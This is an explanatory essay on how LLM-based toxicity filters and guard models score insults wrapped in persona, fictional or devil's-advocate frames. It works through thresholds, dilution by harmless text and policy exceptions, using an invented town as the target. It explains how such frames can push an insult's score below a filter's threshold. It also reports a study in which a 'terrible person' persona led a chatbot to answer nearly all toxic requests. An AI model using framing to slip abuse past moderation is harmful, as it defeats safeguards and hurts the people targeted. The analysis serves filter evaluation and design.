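# Why LLM-based toxicity filters miss persona and fictional framing, and why devil's-advocate framing is ambiguous to them

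## Toxicity filters and the three frames that change their verdicts

A toxicity filter classifies text as toxic or not under some definition or policy. Newspapers run such filters on reader comments, and AI companies run them on the messages going in and out of chatbots. Early filters were small classifiers that scored comments for rudeness. Many current ones are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Developers either fine-tune these models for the job or simply prompt them for a verdict.

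People sometimes write offensive words that don't express their own views. A novelist writes a bigot's dialogue, or a student defends an offensive view because she was assigned that side in a debate. The *frame* is the text around such a passage that tells the reader who is speaking and in what capacity. The *embedded content* is the passage itself, which a filter would judge on its own if the frame were removed. Filters sometimes flag embedded content when it appears alone but pass it when it appears within a frame. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on what "toxic" means, and people agree on that less than the wide use of filters would suggest.

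### What counts as toxic

Most researchers start from the definition of toxicity used by Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a ...". Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's end date, but the definition will remain in use because researchers already paste it into LLM prompts.

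Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions for the people who labelled its training data accepted either. A rude comment that drives nobody away therefore counts as toxic under the labelling instructions but not under the published definition. Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxicity makes people leave, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there.

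Readers also disagree with one another. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ respondents, young adults and people who had been harassed were more likely than others to flag a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan. Institutions also have their own definitions. The law covers categories such as incitement and threats. Meta's rules cover direct attacks over protected characteristics when the target is people rather than ideas or institutions. Dataset makers write guidelines to get their annotators to agree. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, observe that the same utterance can be lawful, removable from a platform, toxic in one dataset and non-toxic in another without any of these bodies contradicting itself.

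The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives an idea of the size of the problem. Qwen3Guard is a filter that sorts text into safe, unsafe and controversial, where controversial means that whether the text is harmful depends on context or on whose rules apply. Its developers scored the same eight-billion-parameter model twice, once counting controversial text as unsafe (the strict reading) and once as safe (the lenient reading). On the Aegis benchmark, the strict reading had an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, here out of 100) of 91.4, against 76.0 for the lenient reading. On ToxicChat, the lenient reading scored higher, with 82.8 against 68.9. Since the model was the same each time, the most likely explanation is that the makers of the two benchmarks drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

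To settle hard questions in building a test set on Jigsaw's definition, *Critical Perspectives* (2023) assumes that the writer of every text was knowingly malicious. This makes the labels consistent, but it also means they ignore framing, since a novelist and a bigot get the same label for the same sentence.

### Three kinds of filter, in three positions

An *encoder classifier* is a fairly small neural network that reads a text and returns a score for each of a fixed set of categories. Perspective is one, and so is Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to it. Detoxify's documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues quote, includes a warning that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

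A *guard model* is a language model that developers have fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta built the first Llama Guard from Llama-2-7B, a general model with seven billion parameters, and it checks both user prompts and AI responses against a list of risks. Google's ShieldGemma and the Qwen Team's Qwen3Guard are also guard models. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a policy as part of their input, so whoever writes the policy defines what counts as unsafe. This is convenient for the deployer, but two sites running the same guard model may be using different definitions.

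A *generalist filter* is a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, prompted to judge whether a text is toxic. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 filters, specialised and generalist, on the same material. The best systems of both classes detected 93–96% of the harmful texts in plain content moderation, and the specialised ones ran about five times faster. But *BELLS-O* excluded borderline cases from its set of user requests, so the similar detection rates are weak evidence about how the two classes compare on framed material.

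The three frames overlap in practice. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents an encoder that performs the same task as a guard model at a fraction of the size, and lists robustness to "roleplay-framed harmful intent" as future work.

Developers put these filters in three positions. A filter on user input checks what people submit, such as a comment under an article or a prompt to a chatbot. A filter on model output checks the chatbot's reply. A filter on training data checks a model's training documents and drops the ones it flags; Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 papers that used Perspective this way. The position affects the form a frame takes and the consequences of an error. User input is often only a request for a story, with nothing offensive in it yet, while the output is the story itself. In training data, the text may be a whole novel, and a false alarm is easy to overlook because the discarded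 text never reaches the model.

### One insult in four versions

Take an insult against the people of Pellwick, a town that does not exist.

| Version | Text | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | People from Pellwick are too dim to boil an egg. | The writer's |
| Persona frame | Speaking as Gorse, the innkeeper in our game: people from Pellwick are too dim to boil an egg. | A role that the writer plays |
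| Fictional frame | Gorse slammed the till shut. "People from Pellwick are too dim to boil an egg," he told the empty bar. | A character in a scene that the writer narrates |
| Debate frame | Let me play devil's advocate: people from Pellwick are too dim to boil an egg. | The writer's, with no claim to believe them |

A *persona frame* assigns the words to a role or character that the writer or a chatbot plays. A *fictional frame* presents them as part of a story, script or imagined scenario. A *debate frame* presents them as an argument made for discussion. Persona and fictional frames overlap, but the story about Gorse, unlike the game, has a narrator who is not Gorse. All three framed versions are *framed rewrites* of the plain insult, which keep its embedded content and add a frame.

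The ten words about the egg, their target and the low opinion they express stay the same throughout. If someone copied them out of the story and posted them on a Pellwick community page, the words would be a plain insult again. The frames change who is speaking, whether the writer vouches for the opinion, and probably how the words affect readers. A reader from Pellwick can dislike Gorse without concluding that the author dislikes Pellwick, but may be less forgiving of the devil's advocate, who hasn't attributed the opinion to anyone else.

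Berezin and colleagues' notation can express this difference. They define toxicity for an event $e_a = (x, C, a)$, where $x$ is the utterance, $C$ its context and $a$ the audience. The toxicity of the event is $\tau(e_a) = g(\nu(e_a), \sigma(e_a))$, where $\nu$ is how far this audience perceives a breach of norms and $\sigma$ is how much stress the event causes them, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The function $g$ never falls when either quantity rises, and it is zero when either is zero. The product of the two meets these conditions. With invented values, the plain insult might have $\nu = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ for a Pellwick reader, which gives a product of 0.4. In the story, the same sentence $x$ might have values of 0.2 and 0.1, which gives 0.02. A text-only filter, however, receives the frame and the insult as one string, without $x$ and $C$ separated.

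The same paper calls for tests of whether a filter's verdict changes when a new context changes what an utterance does, and whether it stays the same when a new form carries the same harm. A framed rewrite could belong in either test. Flagging it is an error if the story makes the insult harmless, but passing it is an error if the story is a thin cover for an attack on a real group. The notation doesn't show which reading is correct for a given text.

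Small changes of wording can also change a verdict, even when the insult and its frame stay the same. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5, a general-purpose model, label 1.25 million news comments. It flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those with four or more, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. If Gorse had addressed his remark to "you people from Pellwick", a different verdict might have been due more to the pronoun than to the innkeeper. A fair comparison of frames has to keep such details constant.

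### Use and mention

Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the word "bananas". A sentence saying that bananas have a peel uses the word, while a sentence about how many letters it has, or about Dan having said it, mentions the word. The distinction matters for filters because people who object to an insult often have to repeat it. "Calling people from Pellwick too dim to boil an egg is a tired joke" contains the insult and opposes it. Online, writers often leave out the quotation marks, so a filter has to interpret the whole sentence even in this easy case.

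Gorse's line in the story is neither clearly use nor clearly mention. Inside the story, he uses the words sincerely and directs them at Pellwick. The author displays the words, which resembles mentioning them, but she doesn't comment on them, and her narrator may never express any distance from them. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a quotation can use and mention its words at the same time, and dialogue in fiction seems to do both. The persona version is even harder to classify because it has no narrator and one person supplies both the voice and the opinion.

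A devil's advocate, by contrast, uses the words rather than mentioning them, but withholds belief in what they say. Gligorić and colleagues note that neither using nor mentioning a statement necessarily commits the speaker to its truth. A filter that distinguished use from mention perfectly could therefore still misjudge the debate frame, because it would also have to judge whether the speaker is sincere, and the disclaimer may be the only evidence in the text. They also warn that people can mention harmful words to hide their real intent, so identifying a mention doesn't establish that the speaker's motive is harmless.

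### Counting the errors

A filter's *miss rate* is the share of texts labelled toxic that it passes. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of texts labelled acceptable that it flags. Among the texts the filter flags without a frame, the *evasion rate* is the share it passes once a frame is added.

The miss rate, false-positive rate and evasion rate are each calculated over a different set of comments. In a hypothetical example, raters label 300 plain comments, 100 as toxic and 200 as acceptable, and a filter flags 90 of the toxic ones and 10 of the acceptable ones. Its miss rate is 10 in 100, or 10%, and its false-positive rate is 10 in 200, or 5%. If someone then rewrites the 100 flagged comments as dialogue in short stories and the filter passes 30 of them, the evasion rate is 30 in 100, or 30%.

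It is tempting to read that as 30 failures. But the evasion rate involves no judgement of the stories by anyone except the filter; it compares the filter with itself. Suppose that fresh raters then read the 100 stories and give these labels, also invented:

| | Filter flags | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters say toxic | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Raters say acceptable | 16 | 24 | 40 |

On the stories, the miss rate is again 10% (6 in 60), and the false-positive rate is 40% (16 in 40). This filter's main fault is that it flags too much fiction. If the raters had kept the original 90 toxic labels, and all 30 passes had fallen among them, the miss rate would have been 33%. The diagnosis would then have been the opposite, even though the evasion rate would have been the same.

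A miss rate also means little without the false-positive rate, because a filter can catch more toxic comments just by flagging more comments overall. In the study by Yue and Vance, Haiku labeled 22% of the comments toxic, while only 7.6% were rated toxic by at least half of their human raters.

### A filter's miss and a chatbot's compliance

Many studies of persona and fictional frames measure whether a chatbot complies with a harmful request placed inside a role or a story, rather than whether a filter flags it. A chatbot can refuse a prompt that the filter passed, and it can be willing to answer one that the filter blocked. In a system that runs an input filter, a chatbot and an output filter in sequence, a harmful reply reaches the user only if all three let it through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they let through 30%, 50% and 40% of what reaches them. Then 6% of the harmful requests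 succeed, and a study that reports only this figure doesn't show that the input filter passed 30%.

Waibl and colleagues sort existing benchmarks by this distinction. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two widely cited sets of adversarial prompts, test the language model itself. Researchers sometimes run those prompts through a filter and report its accuracy, but attackers typically optimised the prompts against a particular chatbot, so the score partly depends on that chatbot.

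Waibl and colleagues' benchmark tests filters directly, and its 13 attack techniques include persona and hypothetical framings, but it does not cover the Pellwick case. The team left hate speech out of its jailbreak set because the method needed clear requests to wrap, and hate speech texts are mostly statements. The results therefore concern requests for harmful information inside a role. A filter could detect those requests well and still wrongly flag or wrongly pass an innkeeper's opinion of his neighbours.

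## How an LLM filter scores a text inside a frame

In most LLM filters, the deployer's software puts a policy and a text into one prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the software compares the result with a threshold. A frame changes the text in the prompt, so it can change the probabilities.

### The prompt

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) writes the prompt $q$ as three pieces of text joined together:

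$$q = \operatorname{concat}(I, P, C)$$

Here $I$ is the instruction, $P$ is the policy and $C$ is the content to judge. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, a statement of whose messages to judge, the conversation itself, and the answer format.

Gorse's story goes into the slot for $C$. The Llama Guard 4 template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* marks each message only as coming from the user or the agent (the chatbot), so the model has to work out from the prose which words are Gorse's and which are the narrator's.

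The template also determines whether the filter receives the frame. When Llama Guard 4 classifies a chatbot's reply, the prompt includes the user's message as context. Suppose a user asks for a line of dialogue for a rude innkeeper, and the chatbot answers with just the words about Pellwick and the egg. The frame is in the user's request, so a filter that receives only the reply gets a plain insult.

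### From probabilities to a verdict

An LLM writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In Llama Guard, "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the filter's score is available as soon as the model has computed the probabilities for the first token of its output. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes the same method for a later version.

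The simplest rule is to choose the more probable answer. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, use it with "yes" and "no" as the labels for hate speech:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{\text{yes},\, \text{no}\}} P(y \mid q)$$

A deployer who wants to adjust how strict the filter is needs a score as well as a label. The ShieldGemma Team (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, computes one from $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$, the log-likelihoods of the two answers:

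$$s = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}/T} + \alpha}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}/T} + e^{\ell_{\text{no}}/T} + 2\alpha}$$

Raising $T$ above 1 or $\alpha$ above 0 pulls extreme scores towards the middle. The team's own evaluation used $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, which leaves the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The filter then flags the text if

$$s \geq \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. At $\tau = 0.5$ this gives the same verdict as choosing the more probable answer, apart from ties. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* instead sets $\tau$ on a validation set, a sample of labelled texts kept aside for the purpose. The target there can be a level of precision (the share of flagged texts that really are violations), a level of recall (the share of violations that the filter flags, or one minus the miss rate), or a balance of the costs of the two errors.

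ShieldGemma scores each harm category separately, and its team uses the highest score as the overall verdict. A frame therefore gets a text past the filter only if every category's score is below the threshold. Suppose the story about Gorse cut the hate score from 0.85 to 0.43 but left the harassment score at 0.55. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would still flag it.

Some newer filters, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, write out their reasoning before they give a label. OpenAI fine-tuned this open model to classify text under a policy the deployer supplies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts it with models that return a confidence score. A frame can also affect such a filter's verdict through its reasoning. For instance, the model might write that Gorse is only a character and then label the text accordingly.

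### The Pellwick insult at two thresholds

The effect of a frame is easiest to follow in the log-odds of the score $s$, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. With ShieldGemma's evaluation settings, this equals $\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}}$. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and higher scores have positive log-odds.

Suppose the plain insult scores 0.85 and a frame lowers its log-odds by 2. Both numbers are invented. The plain log-odds are $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$, the framed log-odds are about $-0.27$, and the framed score is

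$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{0.27}} \approx 0.43$$

| Version | Log-odds | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain insult | 1.73 | 0.85 | Flag | Flag |
| Framed insult | −0.27 | 0.43 | Pass | Flag |

The same frame wouldn't get a harsher insult past the filter, because a score of 0.99 would fall only to 0.93. At a threshold of 0.5, a drop of 2 in log-odds lets through texts whose plain scores lie between 0.5 and about 0.88. At a threshold of 0.4, the range is 0.4 to about 0.83. Lowering the threshold therefore catches the milder insult but doesn't end evasion, because some of the even milder texts that the filter now flags will pass once they have a frame. A test set full of mild insults can also produce a higher evasion rate than a set of severe ones, even if the frame lowers the log-odds by the same amount in both.

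The lower threshold also flags more harmless texts. Suppose a forum receives 9,800 harmless comments and 200 toxic ones a day. If moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the miss rate from 20% to 10% and raises the false-positive rate from 3% to 8%, the filter catches 20 more toxic comments a day and flags 490 more harmless ones. Many of the extra false alarms would probably be comments that repeat insulting words for a good reason, such as a complaint that calling Pellwick people dim is a tired joke.

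Real models can already flag too much at the ordinary threshold. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) had three small open models answer yes or no for each of 119,675 sentences from a Jigsaw dataset, of which 10.8% were toxic. Llama-3-8B found 98% of the toxic sentences but flagged 37% of the whole set, which works out to about 30% of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B flagged fewer, roughly 13% of the harmless sentences. Both models had been told to answer "no" if unsure. A deployer using either one would have good reason to raise the threshold, which would let more framed insults through.

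The drop of 2 is made up, but changes to the prompt can shift log-odds far enough to reverse verdicts. Yuan and colleagues added a Myers–Briggs personality type to the instructions of four models and then had them classify posts. Qwen2.5-7B gave different answers on 63% of the posts in one dataset when its assigned type changed by one letter, from ENFP to ESFP. As ESFP, it had positive log-odds for every post. However, the persona was in the filter's instructions rather than in the posts, so the result doesn't show how far a persona frame inside a text would move the score.

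A frame could lower the log-odds by surrounding the insult with harmless words, by making the text unlike the filter's training data, or by bringing the text under an exception written into the policy. Experiments support the explanations based on harmless words and policy exceptions, but those experiments didn't use stories or debates. The training-data explanation is plausible but has much less evidence.

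### Dilution by harmless words

In their main experiment, Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested whether Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B miss harmful sentences in longer texts. They took sentences from three datasets, one each for toxic content, offensive language and hate speech. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences at random, numbered them, and asked each model to list the numbers of the harmful ones.

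The texts ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and up to 30,000 for Qwen and Mistral. Harmful sentences made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of each text. They appeared in the first, middle or last third, or were spread throughout, and were explicit, implicit or a mixture. Ghorbanpour and Fraser repeated each setting 128 times with different random samples.

The clearest test of dilution fixed the number of harmful sentences at a value between 10 and 100, then added harmless ones to bring the total to as many as 200. As harmless sentences were added, Llama-3's recall and precision both fell. Its estimate of how many sentences were harmful stayed close to the true number, but the model increasingly picked the wrong ones. Qwen and Mistral also got worse overall, although their precision held fairly steady.

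In texts of a fixed length, the models found harmful sentences more reliably when there were more of them. Performance averaged over harmful and harmless sentences was best when about a quarter were harmful, because the models began to flag too many harmless ones when half were harmful. The models found harmful sentences most easily at the beginning of a text and least easily at the end, though Mistral did slightly better in the middle on the toxic and offensive datasets.

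The models detected explicit harm more easily than implicit harm, including when they judged one sentence at a time. The table gives their recall on single sentences, in samples split evenly between harmful and harmless sentences.

| Model | Hate speech: explicit / implicit | Offensive: explicit / implicit | Toxic: explicit / implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96% / 88% | 94% / 81% | 99% / 97% |
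| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% / 69% | 87% / 59% | 98% / 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% / 89% | 90% / 72% | 99% / 95% |

Qwen raised the fewest false alarms but also missed the most implicit harm. The other models had high recall partly because they flagged so much. On the balanced hate-speech sample, Llama-3 and Mistral each flagged about 76% of the sentences, though only half were hateful.

Models caught a smaller share of harmful sentences in long texts than when they judged the same sentences alone, but they also flagged harmless sentences less often. When only 5% or 10% of the text was harmful, Llama-3's overall performance on hate speech and offensive language was slightly better in long texts. Surrounding harmless sentences seem to make a model less likely to flag anything, which reduces false alarms on ordinary fiction but also lets through more abuse disguised as a story.

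How much this dilution effect applies to frames depends mostly on their length. "Let me play devil's advocate" adds only five words to the insult, so dilution probably wouldn't explain a changed verdict. But in a 3,000-word chapter, the ten words about the egg are about 0.3% of the text, far below the lowest share in the experiment. Extrapolating from the experiment's trend suggests that a filter would often overlook them.

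There are other reasons for caution. Ghorbanpour and Fraser point out that using unrelated sentences may have made the task easier, since the models didn't have to follow a narrative. Listing every harmful sentence is also harder than giving one verdict on a whole text, since a filter can flag a chapter with six insults after detecting only one. The three models date from 2024 and have seven or eight billion parameters each, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a large current model.

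### Distance from the training data

Guard models learn what counts as harmful from fairly few examples. The ShieldGemma Team fine-tuned its models on 10,500 examples, most of them synthetic. A language model generated prompts and replies from combinations of harm type, topic, locale and use, such as emails, tweets and FAQs. Inan and colleagues took opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected to study harmlessness, and had a Llama model write replies. They trained on three quarters of their 13,997 labelled examples.

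A page of narrated dialogue about an innkeeper probably looks unlike most of the fine-tuning data. The underlying language models were presumably trained on a great deal of fiction, but fine-tuning taught them which texts to call unsafe. The page's unfamiliarity alone doesn't determine whether its score goes up or down. A model that learned mainly that insulting words mean "unsafe" will flag the page, while one that learned that insults in the writer's own voice mean "unsafe" may pass it.

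*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports a case in which an unfamiliar kind of text was flagged more often. The study tested filters on 300 social media posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed. People from those communities had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. WildGuard, a guard model designed for conversations between people and chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post as a harmful request, though none of the posts was a request. The slurs alone may well have caused this, whatever the format. Isolating the effect of training data would require fine-tuning the same model with and without framed examples and comparing its scores on the same stories.

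### Exceptions written into the policy

Sometimes a frame lowers the score because the policy requires it to. The first Llama Guard's policy, which Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still includes, lists what a chatbot should not do and what it can do in each category. The later policies in the table come from Meta, the ShieldGemma Team and OpenAI.

| Policy | Wording that bears on frames |
|---|---|
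| First Llama Guard, violence and hate (2023) | Can "discuss the topics of hate and violence" |
| Llama Guard 4, hate | No exception |
| ShieldGemma, hate speech | Allows "a reference to a protected individual or group in a positive manner" |
| ShieldGemma, violence | Covers extreme injury or death "without historical or educational context" |
| OpenAI's dangerous-content policy for teenagers | Allows "news reporting without replicable detail" |

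The exceptions cover discussion, education and news, but neither Meta's two policies nor ShieldGemma's category definitions exempt fiction or quotation. A devil's advocate could claim to be discussing hate, which the first Llama Guard's policy allows, but the same category prohibits creating insults based on protected characteristics. Llama Guard 4's hate category drops the allowance for discussion. Under it, AI models also should not create content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes", which arguably covers the remark about Pellwick with or without Gorse.

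Some definitions can exclude framed text without listing an exception for it. The ShieldGemma Team's example fine-tuning instruction prohibits content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate", and a novelist who writes a bigot's dialogue may be doing none of these. But a filter's output may not follow the wording of its definition. Chance and Chang argue that a reclaimed slur doesn't "demean or dehumanize" anyone and so falls outside Llama Guard 3's definition of hate. Llama Guard 3 still flagged many of the posts that reclaimed slurs, largely under the same categories as the posts that used slurs derogatorily.

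Chance and Chang also added an explicit exception to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average score of the reclaimed posts fell by 0.13, and that of the derogatory posts by 0.06. ShieldGemma's F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system in the study. Yet they conclude that it had not become better at telling the two uses apart. It had been flagging too many reclaimed posts, so lower scores for both kinds of post improved its F1 score but also made it more likely to miss real abuse.

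The larger fall for reclaimed posts doesn't by itself show that the exception worked as intended. If derogatory posts start with higher scores, they will lose less even when the exception shifts the log-odds of both kinds equally. For example, subtracting 0.6 from the log-odds lowers an invented starting score of 0.75 to 0.62, a drop of 0.13, and one of 0.91 to 0.85, a drop of 0.06.

This is the best evidence that a written exception can lower a filter's score, and it suggests that the effect can spread to texts the exception wasn't meant to cover. An exception for fiction might likewise let through more novels, but also more abuse that only looks like a story. The size of the effect may differ, though, because a story usually contains more signs of whether an exception applies than a short post with a slur does.

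Llama Guard's training suggests one reason why filters might apply exceptions crudely. Inan and colleagues removed the violated categories from some prompts and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to judge only by the categories listed in the prompt. This gave it practice with whole categories being included or left out, but not with a clause that exempts some texts within a category.

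Longer policies only partly solve the problem. In its guide to gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, which leaves limited room for separate rules and examples for fiction, quotation and debate. OpenAI also says there that adding more policies to the same prompt slightly reduces accuracy. In OpenAI's tests, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model had a multi-policy accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model OpenAI made it from.

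Some policies also count a fictional frame against a text, so a filter that follows them should sometimes give a text a higher score because it is a story. OpenAI's safety policies for teenagers include one on romantic or violent roleplay, and the dangerous-content policy in the table treats "narrative walkthroughs" of a dangerous activity as violations if they effectively show how to do it.

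## Persona and fiction: when the words belong to someone else

A policy may forbid promoting hatred but allow stories about hateful people. To apply it, a filter has to decide what the writer is doing with the embedded content, which is the problem of *attribution*. The writer of the insult about Pellwick could be doing one of three things. She may assert it, as in the plain version. She may depict it by showing a character who holds that opinion. Or she may use the depiction to insult the people of Pellwick, for instance by posting the scene with Gorse on a Pellwick community page the day after the town's quiz team lost.

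Whether the scene only depicts Gorse or serves to provoke people depends on where it appears, who is likely to read it, and how much story surrounds the remark. The writer's private opinion doesn't settle this, since a novelist may agree with Gorse and still only be depicting him, and someone with nothing against Pellwick can post the scene on the community page just to annoy people. The wording doesn't always settle it either, because the scene can be identical in both places. A filter that receives only the text has evidence about the story but little or none about the place and the readers.

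### Depiction and endorsement

The argument for passing depicted insults is that fiction needs characters who are wrong. It would be hard to write a novel about small-town prejudice without a prejudiced character, and if Gorse's opinions counted as the author's, even a novel attacking them would count as toxic. Readers rarely make that mistake, partly because they can see from a cover or genre label what they are reading. *"YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!" Affirmative Narration as Interactional Strategy* (2026) calls such signals paratextual conventions, and notes that novels, films and games have them but chatbots do not yet. Some communities have built their rules around the freedom to depict. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of roleplay with character chatbots, cites research on the fan-fiction archive AO3, whose governance emphasises freedom of expression alongside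 safeguards for consent and safety.

The reply is that a slur aimed at a real person or group harms its reader even when a fictional character says it. Someone who has often had a slur shouted at them may react to the word before working out which character is speaking. Perspective API's definition of toxicity fits this reply because it depends on how readers react, not on what the writer intended. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), parents and experts similarly worried that violent roleplay could normalise unsafe behaviour for young users, even though everyone involved knew it was fiction. This is an opinion, not a measurement of harm, but the people who hold it would have to deal with any harm that resulted. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* also warns that adults can use fictional sexual roleplay with childlike characters to rehearse exploitative behaviour.

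Both arguments can be right about the same text, because one is about what the writer did and the other is about the effect on readers. Attribution decides most cases under a policy against promoting hatred, but under a definition based on the effect on readers, it matters only as far as it changes that effect. The argument from depiction is weakest when the target is real, the people targeted are reading, and they didn't choose to read fiction. The scene on the community page meets all three conditions, but a copy of the novel in Pellwick's library doesn't, because its readers choose to take it off the shelf and open it.

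### Removing the frame

One way to detect an insult disguised as fiction is to remove the fictional frame and ask whether the remaining words would still do the harm if they reached the same readers in the same place. In Berezin and colleagues' notation, this test keeps the utterance $x$ and the audience $a$ but removes part of the context $C$.

Suppose someone posts this on the Pellwick page: "A short story. Gorse said people from Pellwick are too dim to boil an egg. The end." Without the fictional frame, the post is a plain insult where the people it insults can read it. That insult would do the harm, and the three-sentence story hardly softens it. By the test, the filter should flag the post, which seems right.

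The test works even better on instructions. If a fictional character accurately explains how to do something dangerous, the explanation works just as well for a reader who skips the story. The harm doesn't depend on who is speaking, so deleting the speaker loses nothing relevant. An insult is different because much of its force comes from someone meaning it.

That difference is why the test goes wrong with novels. Suppose Gorse is the villain of a 300-page book. He loses his customers and then his inn because of his contempt for Pellwick, and in the last chapter a Pellwick cook buys the place. Deleting the frame from his remark leaves the same ten words as before. If the book has readers in Pellwick, the test's result is again that the words would hurt them, so the villain's remark fails and the book fails with it. The test can't distinguish the novel from the three-sentence post because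 it deletes everything that differs between them.

The same would happen to most convincing villains. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a roleplay benchmark that includes Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel boy king of *Game of Thrones*, in a scene where he threatens to behead a man in a hungry crowd. Without the story, his words are a death threat, but the man is fictional, so no real person is threatened.

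Real filters make this mistake. *YouthSafe* (2025), which presents a safety benchmark and a guard model for young people's conversations with AI, reports false alarms on fictional or cinematic dialogue. In one, a chatbot playing a killer remarks on how different the user is from its other victims. The model flagged the exchange as a real risk, although it was plainly roleplay and neither side was threatening the other.

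Cruder methods such as word lists have this problem too, because they can't attribute words to anyone. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used a word list to find insults and threats in what people write to chatbots, with a rule that discounted matches in long messages. The rule removed about a quarter of the flags in each category. The study describes matches in long messages as less reliable because those messages often contain pasted books, fiction or code. Discounting them is a rough substitute for attribution, and it would also miss a real threat at the end of a long message.

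The test is therefore more useful for clearing texts than for condemning them. If the words would be harmless without the frame, the frame probably isn't hiding anything, although a story can occasionally add a target or a meaning. If the words would be harmful, the filter still has to consider the frame, starting with whether the target exists outside the story. *GLiGuard*, which describes a small encoder that does a guard model's job, reports that a benchmark had labelled a request for Frodo Baggins's driving licence number unsafe. The encoder passed the request, which was reasonable because Frodo is a fictional character. The same request about a neighbour would be an invasion of privacy.

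### Three meanings of "persona"

Research on personas and toxicity covers three quite different set-ups, and results from one often don't apply to the others.

| Who has the role | Where the role is written | Pellwick example |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker in the text | In the text under review | Gorse gives his opinion of Pellwick in a scene |
| The chatbot | In the chatbot's instructions | A games company tells its chatbot to play Gorse |
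| The filter | In the filter's instructions | A forum tells its filter to judge comments as a Pellwick resident would |

A speaker in the text affects how a filter should interpret the words. A role given to the chatbot affects which words it produces, and a role given to the filter can change its verdict on the same text. Only the speaker in the text is always part of what the filter judges. The chatbot's role frames the text for the filter only if the filter also receives the instructions that set up the role.

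### A role for the chatbot

The best-known study of personas, *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023), examined the chatbot's output. The researchers gave gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, 90 personas, ranging from named politicians, journalists and athletes to simple descriptions such as "a good person" and "a bad person". They used the system prompt to tell the model to copy the persona's style and choice of words. They then asked it for remarks about 123 subjects, including countries, religions and professions, and had it complete 2,000 phrases from an existing dataset. Perspective scored the replies from 0 to 1.

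| Persona | Toxicity of remarks | Chance of answering a request for toxic remarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% |
| A terrible person | 0.64 | 94% |

The rise from 0.11 to 0.64 is the "sixfold" increase that later papers often repeat. The absolute scores are high because most of the prompts asked for something negative, such as "something bad" about a country, and the team took the highest score out of five replies. Both choices applied to every persona, so the comparison between personas is still fair. The last column matters at least as much as the toxicity scores. The model usually refused without a persona but almost always answered as a terrible person, so the persona weakened the refusals as well as making the remarks nastier.

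The result is now mainly of historical interest because the team queried the model in March 2023. Perspective gave the in-character replies high scores, so the experiment shows the filter detecting much of the personas' toxicity rather than missing it.

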